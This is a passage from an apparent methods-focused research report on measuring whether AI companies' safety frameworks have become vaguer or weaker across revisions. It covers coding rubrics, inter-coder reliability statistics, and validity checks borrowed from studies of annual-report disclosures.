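A commitment can score well overall even when one weak element makes it ineffective. The promise of outside testing scores 8 out of 8 when it specifies "at least 20 working days". Changing only that phrase to "sufficient time" lowers the action score to 1 point, but the commitment still scores 7 out of 8. Coders should therefore report the lowest element score beside the total.

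Obligation and precision should be scored separately. Koremenos once combined precision with other features, such as length, into an index of how complete each treaty was. Adding the features together gave a correlation of −0.03 between the index and the delegation of disputes to arbitrators or courts, while a statistical method that weighted them differently gave −0.45. The weights in a combined score for frameworks could likewise determine the result.

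### Three commitments coded

These invented commitments show how the scale works:

- **Access:** "The head of security must revoke an employee's access to the model weights within 24 hours of the employee's last working day."
- **Reports:** "We aim to publish each test report within 30 days of the model's release."
- **Response:** "If testing shows a serious risk, the Safety Officer will promptly take whatever measures the Officer considers necessary."

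| | Access | Reports | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Actor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trigger | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deadline | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Consequence | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Precision | 8/8 (100%) | 8/8 (100%) | 3/8 (38%) |
| Lowest element | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Who decides | Anyone with the access records | Anyone who can see the dates | The Safety Officer |

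The access rule is easy. "Must" is a duty, and the sentence settles who acts, when and how.

The promise about reports is just as precise about the practice but much less firm. If a report appears after 40 days, readers can tell that the company missed its target, but not whether it broke its promise, because it may have tried. "Aim to" therefore adds some vagueness about how much effort is enough. The scale records this vagueness only on the ladder, so a fall from 4 to 2 usually means a commitment has become both weaker and somewhat vaguer.

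The commitment to respond is harder to code. The actor is clear, but the trigger scores 0, assuming the framework doesn't define "serious risk" elsewhere. "Promptly" earns 1 point because it clearly allows a delay of an hour but not a year. The action scores 0 because the Officer could order either a pause in training or a new memo.

The coders might well disagree about its obligation. "Will" suggests a 4, but an Officer who considers no action necessary does not have to act, which looks like a 0. Abbott and colleagues face a similar problem with arms treaties that allow a country to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. They say such a clause softens the obligation, especially because the country judges for itself, but note that its drafters meant it to impose some constraint. Here the better code is 4, because the Officer's discretion has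 already reduced the score for the action. Lowering the obligation score as well would penalize the same words twice. Other researchers could choose differently if they set the rule before coding and apply it to every version.

### What the scale adds and what it costs

Unlike the counts of weak modals and details, the scale gives a lower score to text that leaves a decision to the Safety Officer's discretion, and full marks for precision to "We will never publish the weights of our models". Human coders can also notice when a number depends on the company's own forecast or when a word that seems vague is defined elsewhere.

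The scale won't detect a cut from 20 days to 5 or a rule that covers fewer models. Coders comparing two versions should also note whether the new one requires more, less or the same, and whether its scope has changed. They should compare precision only on elements found in both versions, because deleting a vague consequence would otherwise raise the score.

The seven developers with more than one version of their safety frameworks have published 26 versions in total. If each version had 60 commitments and each commitment took five minutes to code, two coders would each need 130 hours, not counting training or discussing disagreements. Coding identical passages only once would save much of that time, as long as the definitions they rely on have not changed.

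Coders also need written rules for cases like the Safety Officer's. Koremenos gave coders a glossary of definitions and examples so that they would apply concepts consistently over a project lasting years. Koremenos's *Data Files* include the glossary and the full list of questions. Both are useful models for a framework codebook, but its examples would have to come from frameworks.

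## Coding successive framework versions by hand

Researchers have coded the published frameworks in two ways. Stelling and colleagues scored each company's current version against a fixed list of criteria, so later versions can be scored against the same list and compared. Zhu followed each commitment from one version to the next and recorded what happened to it. Neither study was designed to measure whether the frameworks are becoming vaguer, but Zhu released data that other researchers could recode to measure this.

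### Scoring each version against a rubric

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, drew their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that work. The researchers scored each framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

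Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic's version 2.2, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped write, came third with 24%.

Stelling and colleagues argue that vague commitments make it hard to check compliance, predict what a company will decide, or judge whether its plans are adequate. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept in terms that outsiders could verify. The researchers conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies' own experimentation than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

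The rubric can detect some changes in vagueness. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three councils that would review the company's decisions, but version 3.0 mentioned only an "appropriate governance function", which lowered its score for advice and challenge. xAI lost points on four criteria when it replaced "would" with "may" in several places.

However, a framework can also score low because it doesn't mention a topic. The median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%, mostly because companies describe no such role. A short framework with ten clear promises would score badly, and deleting a clear promise would lower the score just as making it vague would. Even a large change on one criterion also has little effect on the total. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, a fall from 75% to 25% on one would lower the total by less than one point.

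### Tracing each commitment

Zhu avoided these problems by making the commitment the unit of analysis. For each revision, the procedure was to:

1. list every commitment in the old version
2. find the passage in the new version that deals with the same matter, even if the company has moved or reworded it
3. decide whether the change is material
4. record the outcome
5. search the new version for commitments that have no counterpart in the old one
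6. check whether the company's own account of the revision discloses each material change.

A change is material if it alters at least one of six dimensions. Suppose a framework contains this invented commitment:

> If a new model fails the Pathogen Test, we will delay release by 30 days, have an outside laboratory review the result and publish the report.

| Dimension | Old wording | New wording |
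|---|---|---|
| Scope | a new model | a new downloadable model |
| Threshold or trigger | fails the Pathogen Test | fails the Pathogen Test twice |
| Actor | an outside laboratory | our own laboratory |
| Strength of obligation | we will | we may |
| Scope of disclosure | publish the report | send the report to our board |
| Consequence | delay release by 30 days | delay release by 5 days |

All six edits weaken the commitment, but none makes it vaguer.

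A commitment counts as *retained* if nothing material has changed. Otherwise it counts as *strengthened*, *weakened*, *removed* or *relocated* (to a companion document or the recommendations for the industry). A commitment with no predecessor counts as *added*. If one part of a commitment became stronger and another weaker, Zhu coded it as *weakened*.

The codebook counts dropping an item from a list as a material change if the list begins with "including", because the list defines what the rule covers. Dropping an item that follows "such as" or "for example" doesn't count, because the rule still applies without it.

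Zhu traced 12 of the 19 revisions, leaving out the five for which Anthropic published a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit) and two others. The resulting sheet has 710 rows, each covering one commitment in one revision.

### How many commitments became weaker

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) were weakened, removed or relocated. The last two columns of the table give the share of material changes, including additions, that the company did not identify in its account. The strict figure also includes changes that the company identified only in part.

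| Revision | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or relocated | Added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 57 | 82% | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 93% | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 32 | 94% | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 23 | 74% | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 38% | 11 | 48% | 11% |
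| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 46% | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 13 | 69% | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 15 | 73% | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, between drafts | 1 | 100% | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 27 | 63% | 7 | No account | No account |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 4 | 25% | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 34 | 71% | 10 | No account | No account |

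By contrast, three revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened, removed or relocated: Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and xAI's December 2025 framework.

The 75% is a share of only the commitments that changed materially. The older versions contained 536 commitments, counting each one again every time the company revised its framework. Companies weakened, removed or relocated about 43% of the 536, and left about as many materially unchanged.

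The 75% also excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. Counting every addition as a strengthening would lower the share to 48%, but that would be too generous, since a new commitment may be trivial and the count for Naver is inflated. Readers still need both figures to judge whether frameworks as a whole now require less of companies.

### Which changes companies announced

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision (a changelog, redline or announcement post) would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

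Suppose a company cuts its testing period from 20 days to 5. The change is *announced* if the changelog includes "we shortened our testing periods", *partially announced* if it includes "we revised our testing periods", and *silent* if it doesn't mention testing periods. Microsoft, for example, began reviewing its framework every twelve months instead of every six, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu coded that as partially announced, because readers couldn't tell whether reviews had become more or less frequent.

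The two rates are

strict silent rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) / all material changes

lenient silent rate = silent changes / all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%.

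On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%, so the gap comes mostly from partial announcements. Companies were about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but less likely to identify the weakening clearly. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may prefer to describe what is new.

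Zhu checked one redline, for Anthropic's version 3.1, and it marked all five material changes. Without it, two of the five would have counted as silent under the strict reading. The redline did not indicate the direction of those two changes.

### Calculating agreement between coders

Coders have to judge whether an edit is material and whether a changelog entry is clear enough, so a reader needs to know whether other coders would have made the same decisions. Stelling and colleagues reviewed one another's scores and revised them until few disagreements remained. That probably improved the scores, but it cannot show how reliable the rubric is. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) explain in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that evidence of reliability has to come from coders who work independently with the same instructions.

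The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two coders agree, but they would agree on many items by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two people sort ten items into two categories. Suppose the items are commitments and the coders decide whether each one changed materially:

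| Commitment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Coder B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

They disagree on four of the ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.40. Together they gave 20 answers, 14 "no" and 6 "yes". If someone drew two of those answers at random, the chance that they would differ is

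2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.10. The coders agreed 60% of the time, but that is barely better than chance.

Alpha can also be low when coders agree on almost everything. If 93% of all answers are "yes", two answers drawn at random differ only about 13% of the time. Coders who disagree on 7% of the items get an alpha of roughly 1 − 0.07/0.13, or 0.46. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports this pattern in four political science datasets, where coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts but alpha was below 0.45. Researchers should therefore report the percentage of agreement alongside alpha.

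### Agreement in Zhu's study

One of Anthropic's Claude models coded all 710 rows. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after checking 45 of them and changing one. The same model then coded every row three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes, had new copies of the model recode those rows, and settled the remaining disagreements. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows.

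The table gives alpha for each comparison. The announcement column covers only rows where the coder had to choose between announced, partially announced and silent.

| Comparison | Material or not | Outcome | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeat runs with one another | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Repeat runs with the final codes | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
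| Recoding of the 249 disputed rows | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Two other Claude models with the final codes | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The 0.43 is less worrying than it looks because the coders agreed on 93% of those rows, nearly all of which were material. The announcement codes are less reliable, since the two other models fell below 0.667, the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of their disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

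The distinction between partially announced and silent changes also shifted during the study. The lenient rate was 53% before the re-examination and 30% after it, which makes it the least secure of the main results. Before the re-examination, the strict rate was 67% and the share of weakenings was 77%. The share of weakenings is steadier but still depends somewhat on the coder. In the 50-row sample, it was 85% with Zhu's codes and 77% or 78% with those of the other two models.

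Zhu wrote the codebook and was the only human to code the data. Repeat runs of one model show that its answers are stable. Hayes and Krippendorff regard agreement between different coders, or reproducibility, as stronger evidence than stability. Using three models from one company provides only a little evidence of reproducibility. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) warns that even models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

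Studies of other texts give mixed evidence on whether people would agree with the models. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models and three doctoral students recode texts from 14 political science studies. All but the oldest model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. But in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models agreed with one another much less than people did (0.23 against 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance). Only human coders can settle this for frameworks, and Zhu has published the materials they would need.

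### Drawing conclusions from twelve revisions

Zhu tried to collect every public version of the frameworks rather than a random sample. The margins of error therefore describe uncertainty about the process that produced these revisions, and so about what similar revisions might look like.

For a share p of n changes, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

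The Wilson interval works better with small numbers than the usual formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n). In xAI's December 2025 revision, one of four changes was a weakening. The usual formula gives a range from −17% to 67%, but a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 5% to 70%, so we can infer very little from those four changes about how xAI tends to revise its framework.

The interval for all 306 changes is 70% to 80%, which is probably too narrow because the formula treats every change as independent. Changes in the same revision are often related. If a company abandons a testing programme, that single decision may remove ten commitments. The 306 changes come from twelve revisions by seven companies, so they contain much less information than 306 separate decisions would.

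When each company is left out in turn, the share of weakenings falls to as low as 67% (without Anthropic) and rises to as high as 78% (without any one of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), so no single company produces the result. Weighting each company equally gives an average of about 71%. Most changes to existing commitments were weakenings at six of the seven companies, all except Meta. If each company were equally likely to lean either way, at least six would lean towards weakening about 6% of the time. This is fairly strong, but far from conclusive, evidence of a tendency towards weakening.

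A permutation test handles clustering when a researcher wants to compare groups of revisions. Three companies' revisions came with a narrative account, such as a blog post, and five revisions came with an itemised changelog. Zhu found strict silent rates of 70% and 61%. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the test keeps each revision's changes together and reassigns the labels:

1. List all 56 ways of choosing three of the eight revisions to label "narrative".
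2. Calculate the gap between the groups for each choice.
3. Count how many gaps are at least as large as the real one.

About seven of the 56 arrangements gave a gap at least as large as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.13, so the form of the account may have made no difference. With only 56 arrangements, the p-value could not have been below 1/56, or about 0.02, however large the gap.

### Why 75% is not a rate of growing vagueness

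Zhu's study measures whether commitments weakened, and precision is not one of its six dimensions. Its finding that 75% of changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment does not mean that 75% of changes, or of commitments, became vaguer.

Some of the weakened commitments did become vaguer. Zhu coded both Google DeepMind's loss of the three named councils and xAI's replacement of a numerical limit on dishonest answers with a general standard as weakenings. Zhu also notes that commitments about triggers and thresholds repeatedly lost numbers. But Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly reviews counts equally towards the 230, and the new interval is as precise as the old one. Removed commitments count too, although they have no new wording that could be vague.

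Vaguer wording can also be missing from the 230. Suppose a company changes "We will consult outside experts, such as the UK AI Security Institute" to "We will consult outside experts". Under the rule on examples, the commitment counts as retained, but readers now know less about who would qualify. A company can also strengthen a commitment in one respect while making it vaguer in another.

The share of changes that made a commitment vaguer could therefore be well below 75%, and the existing codes cannot provide it.

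### Recoding the data for precision

The released sheet contains the old and new wording of the commitments, so much of the work of matching them is done. A researcher could recode it as follows:

1. **Include every row.** Choosing only the weakened rows would assume that vagueness and weakening go together.

2. **Complete the passages.** For some weakened commitments, the sheet gives "NONE" as the new text and identifies the counterpart only in a note. The coder needs that passage from the collection of frameworks.

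3. **Hide the existing codes.** Two people who have not seen Zhu's results should score the passages on the five-element precision scale, in random order and without identifying details.

4. **Test the instructions first.** Nakamura and colleagues raised agreement between their human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64 on one task by clarifying definitions and adding rules for mixed cases. The researcher should make such changes on a pilot sample, then fix the instructions before scoring the rest.

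5. **Use the ordinal version of alpha.** It treats a disagreement between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 1 and 2. In an example by Hayes and Krippendorff, the same ratings produce an alpha of 0.76 when the order of the categories counts and 0.48 when it doesn't.

6. **Compare only commitments with wording in both versions.** Each becomes vaguer, becomes clearer or stays the same. Removed, added and relocated commitments need separate counts.

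7. **Keep the direction of the change in a separate column.** The researcher can then count how many weakened commitments also became vaguer, and how many retained or strengthened ones did.

Coders will still disagree about some passages, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range rather than forcing an answer. If the coders agree that 60 of 200 commitments became vaguer and 100 did not, but cannot settle the other 40, the share that became vaguer is between 30% and 50%.

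To test for a trend, the researcher can take the share of each company's commitments that became vaguer and subtract the share that became clearer. If companies had no tendency either way, each result would be as likely to be positive as negative, so seven companies would have 2⁷, or 128, equally likely combinations of signs. All seven would be positive by chance less than 1% of the time. If the signs are mixed, the researcher can average the seven results and count how many of the 128 combinations give an average at least as high.

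## Checking whether a score measures disclosure quality

To find out whether a score measures what its name implies, a researcher has to compare it with other evidence, because coders can agree on a score that measures something else.

### Four ways to check a score

One check is to compare the score with human judgement, as Hope and colleagues did by having students rate risk sections. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of how researchers check measurements made by language models, found 22 papers that compared them with an existing standard, which people had produced in 16 cases. But five papers did not report how well the human coders agreed, and others reported only low or moderate agreement. Matching a standard is weak evidence if the people who produced it often disagreed. *How we do things with words* (2019) adds that when a property has no objectively correct answer,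 matching human labels may be better evidence of reliability than of validity.

Checking a method against human answers also tests only what people were asked. Dyer and colleagues used software to sort the text of annual reports into topics. They gave assistants sets of six words, such as debt, loan, facility, term, inventory and revolving, and asked which one didn't belong (here, "inventory"). The answers helped the researchers choose the number of topics, but did not test whether their specificity or boilerplate scores measured disclosure quality.

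A score should also agree with other measures of the same property, which psychologists call convergent validity. For example, when "20 working days" becomes "sufficient time", human ratings of precision should fall and language models should answer "cannot tell" more often. Agreement is stronger evidence when the measures work in different ways. Aikawa and Yoshida recalculated specificity using different lists of what counts as a specific item, and some versions ranked companies almost identically, with correlations above 0.99. But every version used the same program to find the items, so they could all share its mistakes.

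Discriminant validity means that a score is distinct from measures of other properties. *Position* (2025) gives the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. Such text is often hostile, but a measure that scores all hostile text the same way measures only hostility. Similarly, a vagueness score should not rise just because a document gets longer. The checklist for text measures in *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) gives a full "yes" for discriminant validity only if researchers have tested it, for example by showing that the score has almost no correlation with document length.

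*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) combines these two ideas in one table of correlations between several properties, each measured by several methods. Suppose people and a language model both rate a set of commitments for vagueness and for reading difficulty. The people's vagueness ratings should correlate fairly well with the model's, say at 0.7. If the model's own ratings of vagueness and difficulty correlate at 0.9, it is probably treating hard sentences as vague ones.

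Finally, a score should help predict later events that depend on the property. In *Lazy Prices*, for example, changes in the wording of annual reports predicted share prices. This test depends on choosing a suitable event, and the events relevant to investors may not be relevant to readers of safety frameworks.

### Seven measures that worsened together

Dyer and colleagues computed seven measures on the same 75,991 annual reports, which lets us check how they relate to one another. All seven moved in the direction that critics of annual reports complain about. The yearly changes below cover 1996 to 2013 and adjust for company size, losses, industry and other characteristics.

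| Measure | Average report | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 45,349 words | +3.9% |
| Words in sentences repeated elsewhere in the report | 3,902 | +9.5% |
| Words in boilerplate sentences | 13,271 | +6.2% |
| Words in sticky sentences | 25,735 | +7.3% |
| Specific items per 1,000 words | 51.9 | −0.74 |
| Informative numbers per 1,000 words | 18.7 | −0.32 |
| Fog index | 21.3 | +0.02 |

Any two measures that rise steadily for 18 years will be correlated, even if they are unrelated, so the correlation isn't strong evidence of a single decline in quality. Counts of repeated, boilerplate and sticky words also tend to rise when a report gets longer. Length grew by 3.9% a year and boilerplate by 6.2%, so boilerplate as a share of the text grew by only about 2.2% a year.

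Comparing topics is a better test, because a common trend over time can't produce the result. These are the medians for five kinds of text:

| Topic | Boilerplate | Sticky | Specific items per 1,000 words | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 26.4 | 26.6 |
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 13.8 | 21.9 |
| Fair value | 36% | 84% | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| Company stock and options | 44% | 69% | 61.8 | 18.7 |
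| Geographic regions | 10% | 62% | 134.3 | 19.9 |

Text about internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, contains three times as much boilerplate as text about risk factors, yet it scores almost twice as high for specificity. This may be because it names organizations that appear in many companies' reports. In a typical paragraph that Dyer and colleagues reprint, an auditor names two of them, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. Text about geographic regions scores highest for specificity, presumably because it contains many place names.

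Dyer and colleagues grouped their 150 topics into 13 categories. Ranking the categories by their published medians gives a correlation of about −0.15 between boilerplate and specificity, and about −0.29 between boilerplate and stickiness. If boilerplate and stickiness both measured poor quality, their correlation should be clearly positive. Thirteen categories are too few to establish the true correlations, but these results don't support treating the measures as interchangeable.

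### How new rules changed the averages

New disclosure requirements are also a simpler explanation for the trends than growing evasiveness. The length of text about risk jumped in 2005, when risk factors became compulsory. Disclosure of fair value (roughly, what an asset would sell for) was almost absent until a new accounting standard took effect in 2007 and 2008, and then added about 4,300 words to the typical report.

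Internal-control text grew sharply in 2004 and 2005, when companies began complying with new requirements under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting. It peaked at about 3,900 words in 2006. Auditors then gained permission to combine two reports into one, and the text shrank to about 2,100 words. Since most of this text was boilerplate, removing it would have improved a report's boilerplate score even if managers were no more candid.

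Dyer and colleagues also examined 16,038 reports from companies outside the United States, which did not have to follow the new US rules on internal controls and risk factors. Those reports contained almost no text on either topic, before or after the rules changed. This makes it less likely that US companies would have added the text without the new rules.

Dyer and colleagues removed the paragraphs on the three growing topics and rescored the rest to see how much those topics contributed to the other trends. A researcher could do the same with a safety framework by removing the passages that respond to SB 53. If the framework appears vaguer only when those passages are included, the company's older promises may not have changed.

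In *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”* (Miller, 2017), a response to the study by Dyer and colleagues, Miller says the study's high-level approach gives a useful overview but urges caution about drawing strong conclusions from any one finding. Dyer and colleagues note that they did not measure how useful the text was and take no position on whether the attributes they measured are desirable.

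### Rewriting without adding detail

Under Japan's 2019 reform, companies were told to describe their risks specifically, in plain language, and to connect them to their business strategy. Aikawa and Yoshida compared reports from 1,977 listed companies for fiscal years 2015 to 2018 with those for 2020 to 2024. They left out 2019 because companies were still adjusting to the reform.

| Measure | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
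|---|---|---|---|
| Stickiness | 0.957 | 0.922 | −0.66 |
| Specificity | 0.055 | 0.049 | −0.13 |
| Readability (higher is easier) | 7.95 | 7.77 | −0.24 |
| Boilerplate | 0.329 | 0.328 | −0.01 |
| Similarity to the strategy section | 0.213 | 0.268 | +0.45 |

The fall in stickiness is larger than it looks, because edits rose from 4.3% to 7.8% of the characters in the two versions, so companies were changing their text nearly twice as much each year. They were also using more of the same vocabulary to discuss risk and strategy. But the text had become harder to read, and its density of specific items had fallen. A regulator who looked only at stickiness and vocabulary would have missed this and might have concluded that the reform had worked.

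Companies probably did give more details in total. The average log length of the risk section rose by 0.49, which means sections grew by about 63%. With specificity down by about 11%, the typical section would contain roughly 45% more specific items. An investor searching for a supplier's name might be better off, but someone reading the whole section would find fewer details per page.

Stickiness and specificity can diverge because changing every word of a warning doesn't require adding a single fact. Consider this invented sentence:

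> Natural disasters may interrupt our operations.

The company might replace it with:

> Severe events affecting our production network could delay the growth targets in our management plan.

The new sentence lowers stickiness and brings the section closer to the company's strategy, but it contains no place, date or amount. It may also be easier to write than a specific warning, because an editor can connect a risk to the strategy by reading the strategy section. To add a figure, someone must calculate it and the company must agree to publish it.

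The results for individual companies fit this explanation. Companies that rewrote more tended to do slightly better on specificity, but the correlation between changes in stickiness and changes in specificity was only −0.14, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation between changes in boilerplate and changes in specificity was 0.03, not distinguishable from zero.

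Aikawa and Yoshida did not have a comparison group of companies exempt from the reform, and most of their later period overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic or its aftermath. The results therefore don't show that the reform reduced specificity. They do show that a large rewrite can leave text less specific, which also matters for frameworks. A developer could replace its promise of at least 20 working days of outside testing with this:

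> An independent evaluator will have adequate opportunity to examine every new system for biological hazards ahead of launch.

Almost all the wording is new, but the promise is vaguer.

### What judges and regulators accept

US law protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong, as long as the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements", so judges sometimes have to rule on whether a company's risk factors were adequate. SEC staff also review risk factors and can request changes in a comment letter. These decisions seem like a natural way to validate a score, since judges and SEC staff have no stake in it.

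Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, compared such decisions with text scores. The 2018 working paper of the same title covers 144 lawsuits and more than 33,000 annual observations of companies that the SEC might have contacted. It measures both a lack of named entities and the use of wording common in the company's industry, which earlier researchers had treated as signs of boilerplate. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.22, so Cazier and colleagues treated them as separate properties.

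In the lawsuits, judges were less likely to find risk factors inadequate when the text was less specific. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for lack of specificity lowered the estimated probability of an unfavourable ruling by 13.7%. The same move towards longer text lowered it by 7.6%, though that result was less certain. Wording common in the industry had no clear effect.

Judges' stated reasons suggest the opposite preference. In a larger set of 409 opinions, judges cited specific or tailored wording 57 times when accepting risk factors, and vague or boilerplate wording 35 times when rejecting them. But their most common reason for rejection, cited 51 times, was that the company had omitted an important risk. General warnings are less likely to omit one. For example, "Natural disasters could disrupt our operations" covers both earthquakes and floods, while "An earthquake could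 stop production in Osaka" covers only earthquakes.

By contrast, companies were less likely to receive an SEC comment letter about their risk factors if they used wording common in their industry, although moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of such wording reduced the probability by only about 0.5%. Cazier and colleagues suggest that SEC staff, who review many companies in one industry, may be less likely to question text that resembles what they usually see. In a sample of 200 letters, the most common request was for more specific information.

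A favourable ruling is therefore good evidence that a warning protected the company, but weak evidence that it informed anyone. Rulings exist only for companies that somebody sued. Getting no SEC letter doesn't mean the SEC approved a disclosure, because it doesn't review every company every year. Vaguer disclosures might also have been better in ways that the study did not measure. According to the published version, other companies in the industry borrow wording more often after a judge finds it adequate, so a court victory can lead to more boilerplate.

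The absence of fines under SB 53 would be an even worse test of a framework's quality. Vague promises are harder to break, so the vaguest frameworks might score best.

### Share prices and safety promises

Share prices are a more reasonable test for annual reports, whose main purpose is to help investors value a company. Prices reflect the decisions of people who lose money if they misunderstand the text. If a score predicts how prices move, it probably measures something investors can use.

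Even then, a market reaction doesn't show which property of the text caused it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, Dyer and colleagues describe an earlier version of their study, in which only one of the three growing topics, risk factors, seemed to give investors new information. Risk factors also have the lowest specificity score of the three. Investors may also react late. Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023), in *Risk Factor Disclosures*, found that prices did not fully respond when companies updated their risk factors during the year, mainly when the updates were important but less specific about how the risk would affect the company. A small reaction to vague text can therefore mean that investors missed useful information in it.

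Share prices would be a misleading check on framework scores because investors and the public may want different things from a framework. Suppose a developer replaces "We will pause training until safeguards are in place" with "Where appropriate, we will pause training until safeguards are in place". Investors might welcome the change because the company could release its next product sooner, and the share price might rise. People who would be harmed by an accident could reasonably see it as a loss, but most of them own no shares in the company, so their view has little effect on the price.

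There are also too few framework revisions for a market test. *Construct validity in accruals quality research* (Nezlobin, Sloan and Giedt, 2022) evaluated a different set of accounting measures partly by whether tests using them could detect realistic differences, and a market test of frameworks would fail that standard. Hope and colleagues needed thousands of annual reports to detect the small effect of specificity on share prices. If share prices moved as much around framework revisions as around annual reports, the average reaction to all 19 revisions would have a standard error of about one percentage point, more than ten times that effect.

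### Better outcomes for testing a framework score

A vagueness score should be higher for commitments that people have more trouble applying. Researchers could test this in three ways.

The simplest is to give independent readers the same kind of cases as the language models, with the same three answers ("kept", "broken" or "cannot tell"), and then calculate

agreement = pairs of readers with the same definite verdict / all pairs of readers

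Two readers who both answer "cannot tell" do not count as agreeing, because neither has said what the commitment requires.

Suppose ten readers judge whether a company kept its commitment when it gave an outside laboratory only three days. If the commitment was "at least 20 working days", all ten should answer "broken", so all 45 pairs of readers would agree. If it was "sufficient time", perhaps four would answer "broken", three "kept" and three "cannot tell". Only nine of the 45 pairs (20%) would then agree on "broken" or "kept".

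Disagreement between readers is the outcome of interest here, provided they are competent and paying attention, whereas in most coding projects it makes the standard less trustworthy. A few cases with obvious answers would help identify readers who are careless or not competent. The group should include people from different professions, since security engineers might all read "prompt" the same way while lawyers read it differently. None of the readers should have helped produce the score.

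Another test is whether the framework helps readers predict what the company will do. Before a model's release, the researcher could ask readers how likely the company is to publish a test report within 30 days. Half would see the framework and half would see only general information about the company. A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

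The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose readers with the framework give a probability of 0.9 that the company will publish on time, and readers without it give 0.6. If the company publishes on time, their scores are 0.01 and 0.16, so the framework improved the forecast. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.81 and 0.36, so the framework made the forecast worse.

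This test therefore measures the company's reliability as well as the clarity of its text. A developer can write a clear promise and break it, so a poor result is not enough to show that the wording was vague. Forecasts are still worth collecting because the public wants to know how a company will behave.

The most direct test is whether outside evaluators can decide, after the event, whether the company kept a commitment. Two teams would examine the same records independently. When a team can't decide, it should record whether more evidence would settle the question. Evaluators may be unable to check "We will revoke access within 24 hours" because they don't have the access logs, which is a transparency problem. They may be unable to check "We will revoke access promptly" even with every log, because "promptly" is vague.

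Because companies may refuse to share the necessary records and few commitments come into play in any one year, the researcher can supplement real cases with fictional ones that include every relevant fact. Different evaluators can also then apply the old and new versions of a commitment to the same events, so any difference in their decisions comes from the wording rather than from a change in the company's conduct. Each evaluator should see only one version, because someone who has just read "20 working days" may interpret "sufficient time" with that number in mind.

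## What happens when companies write for the score

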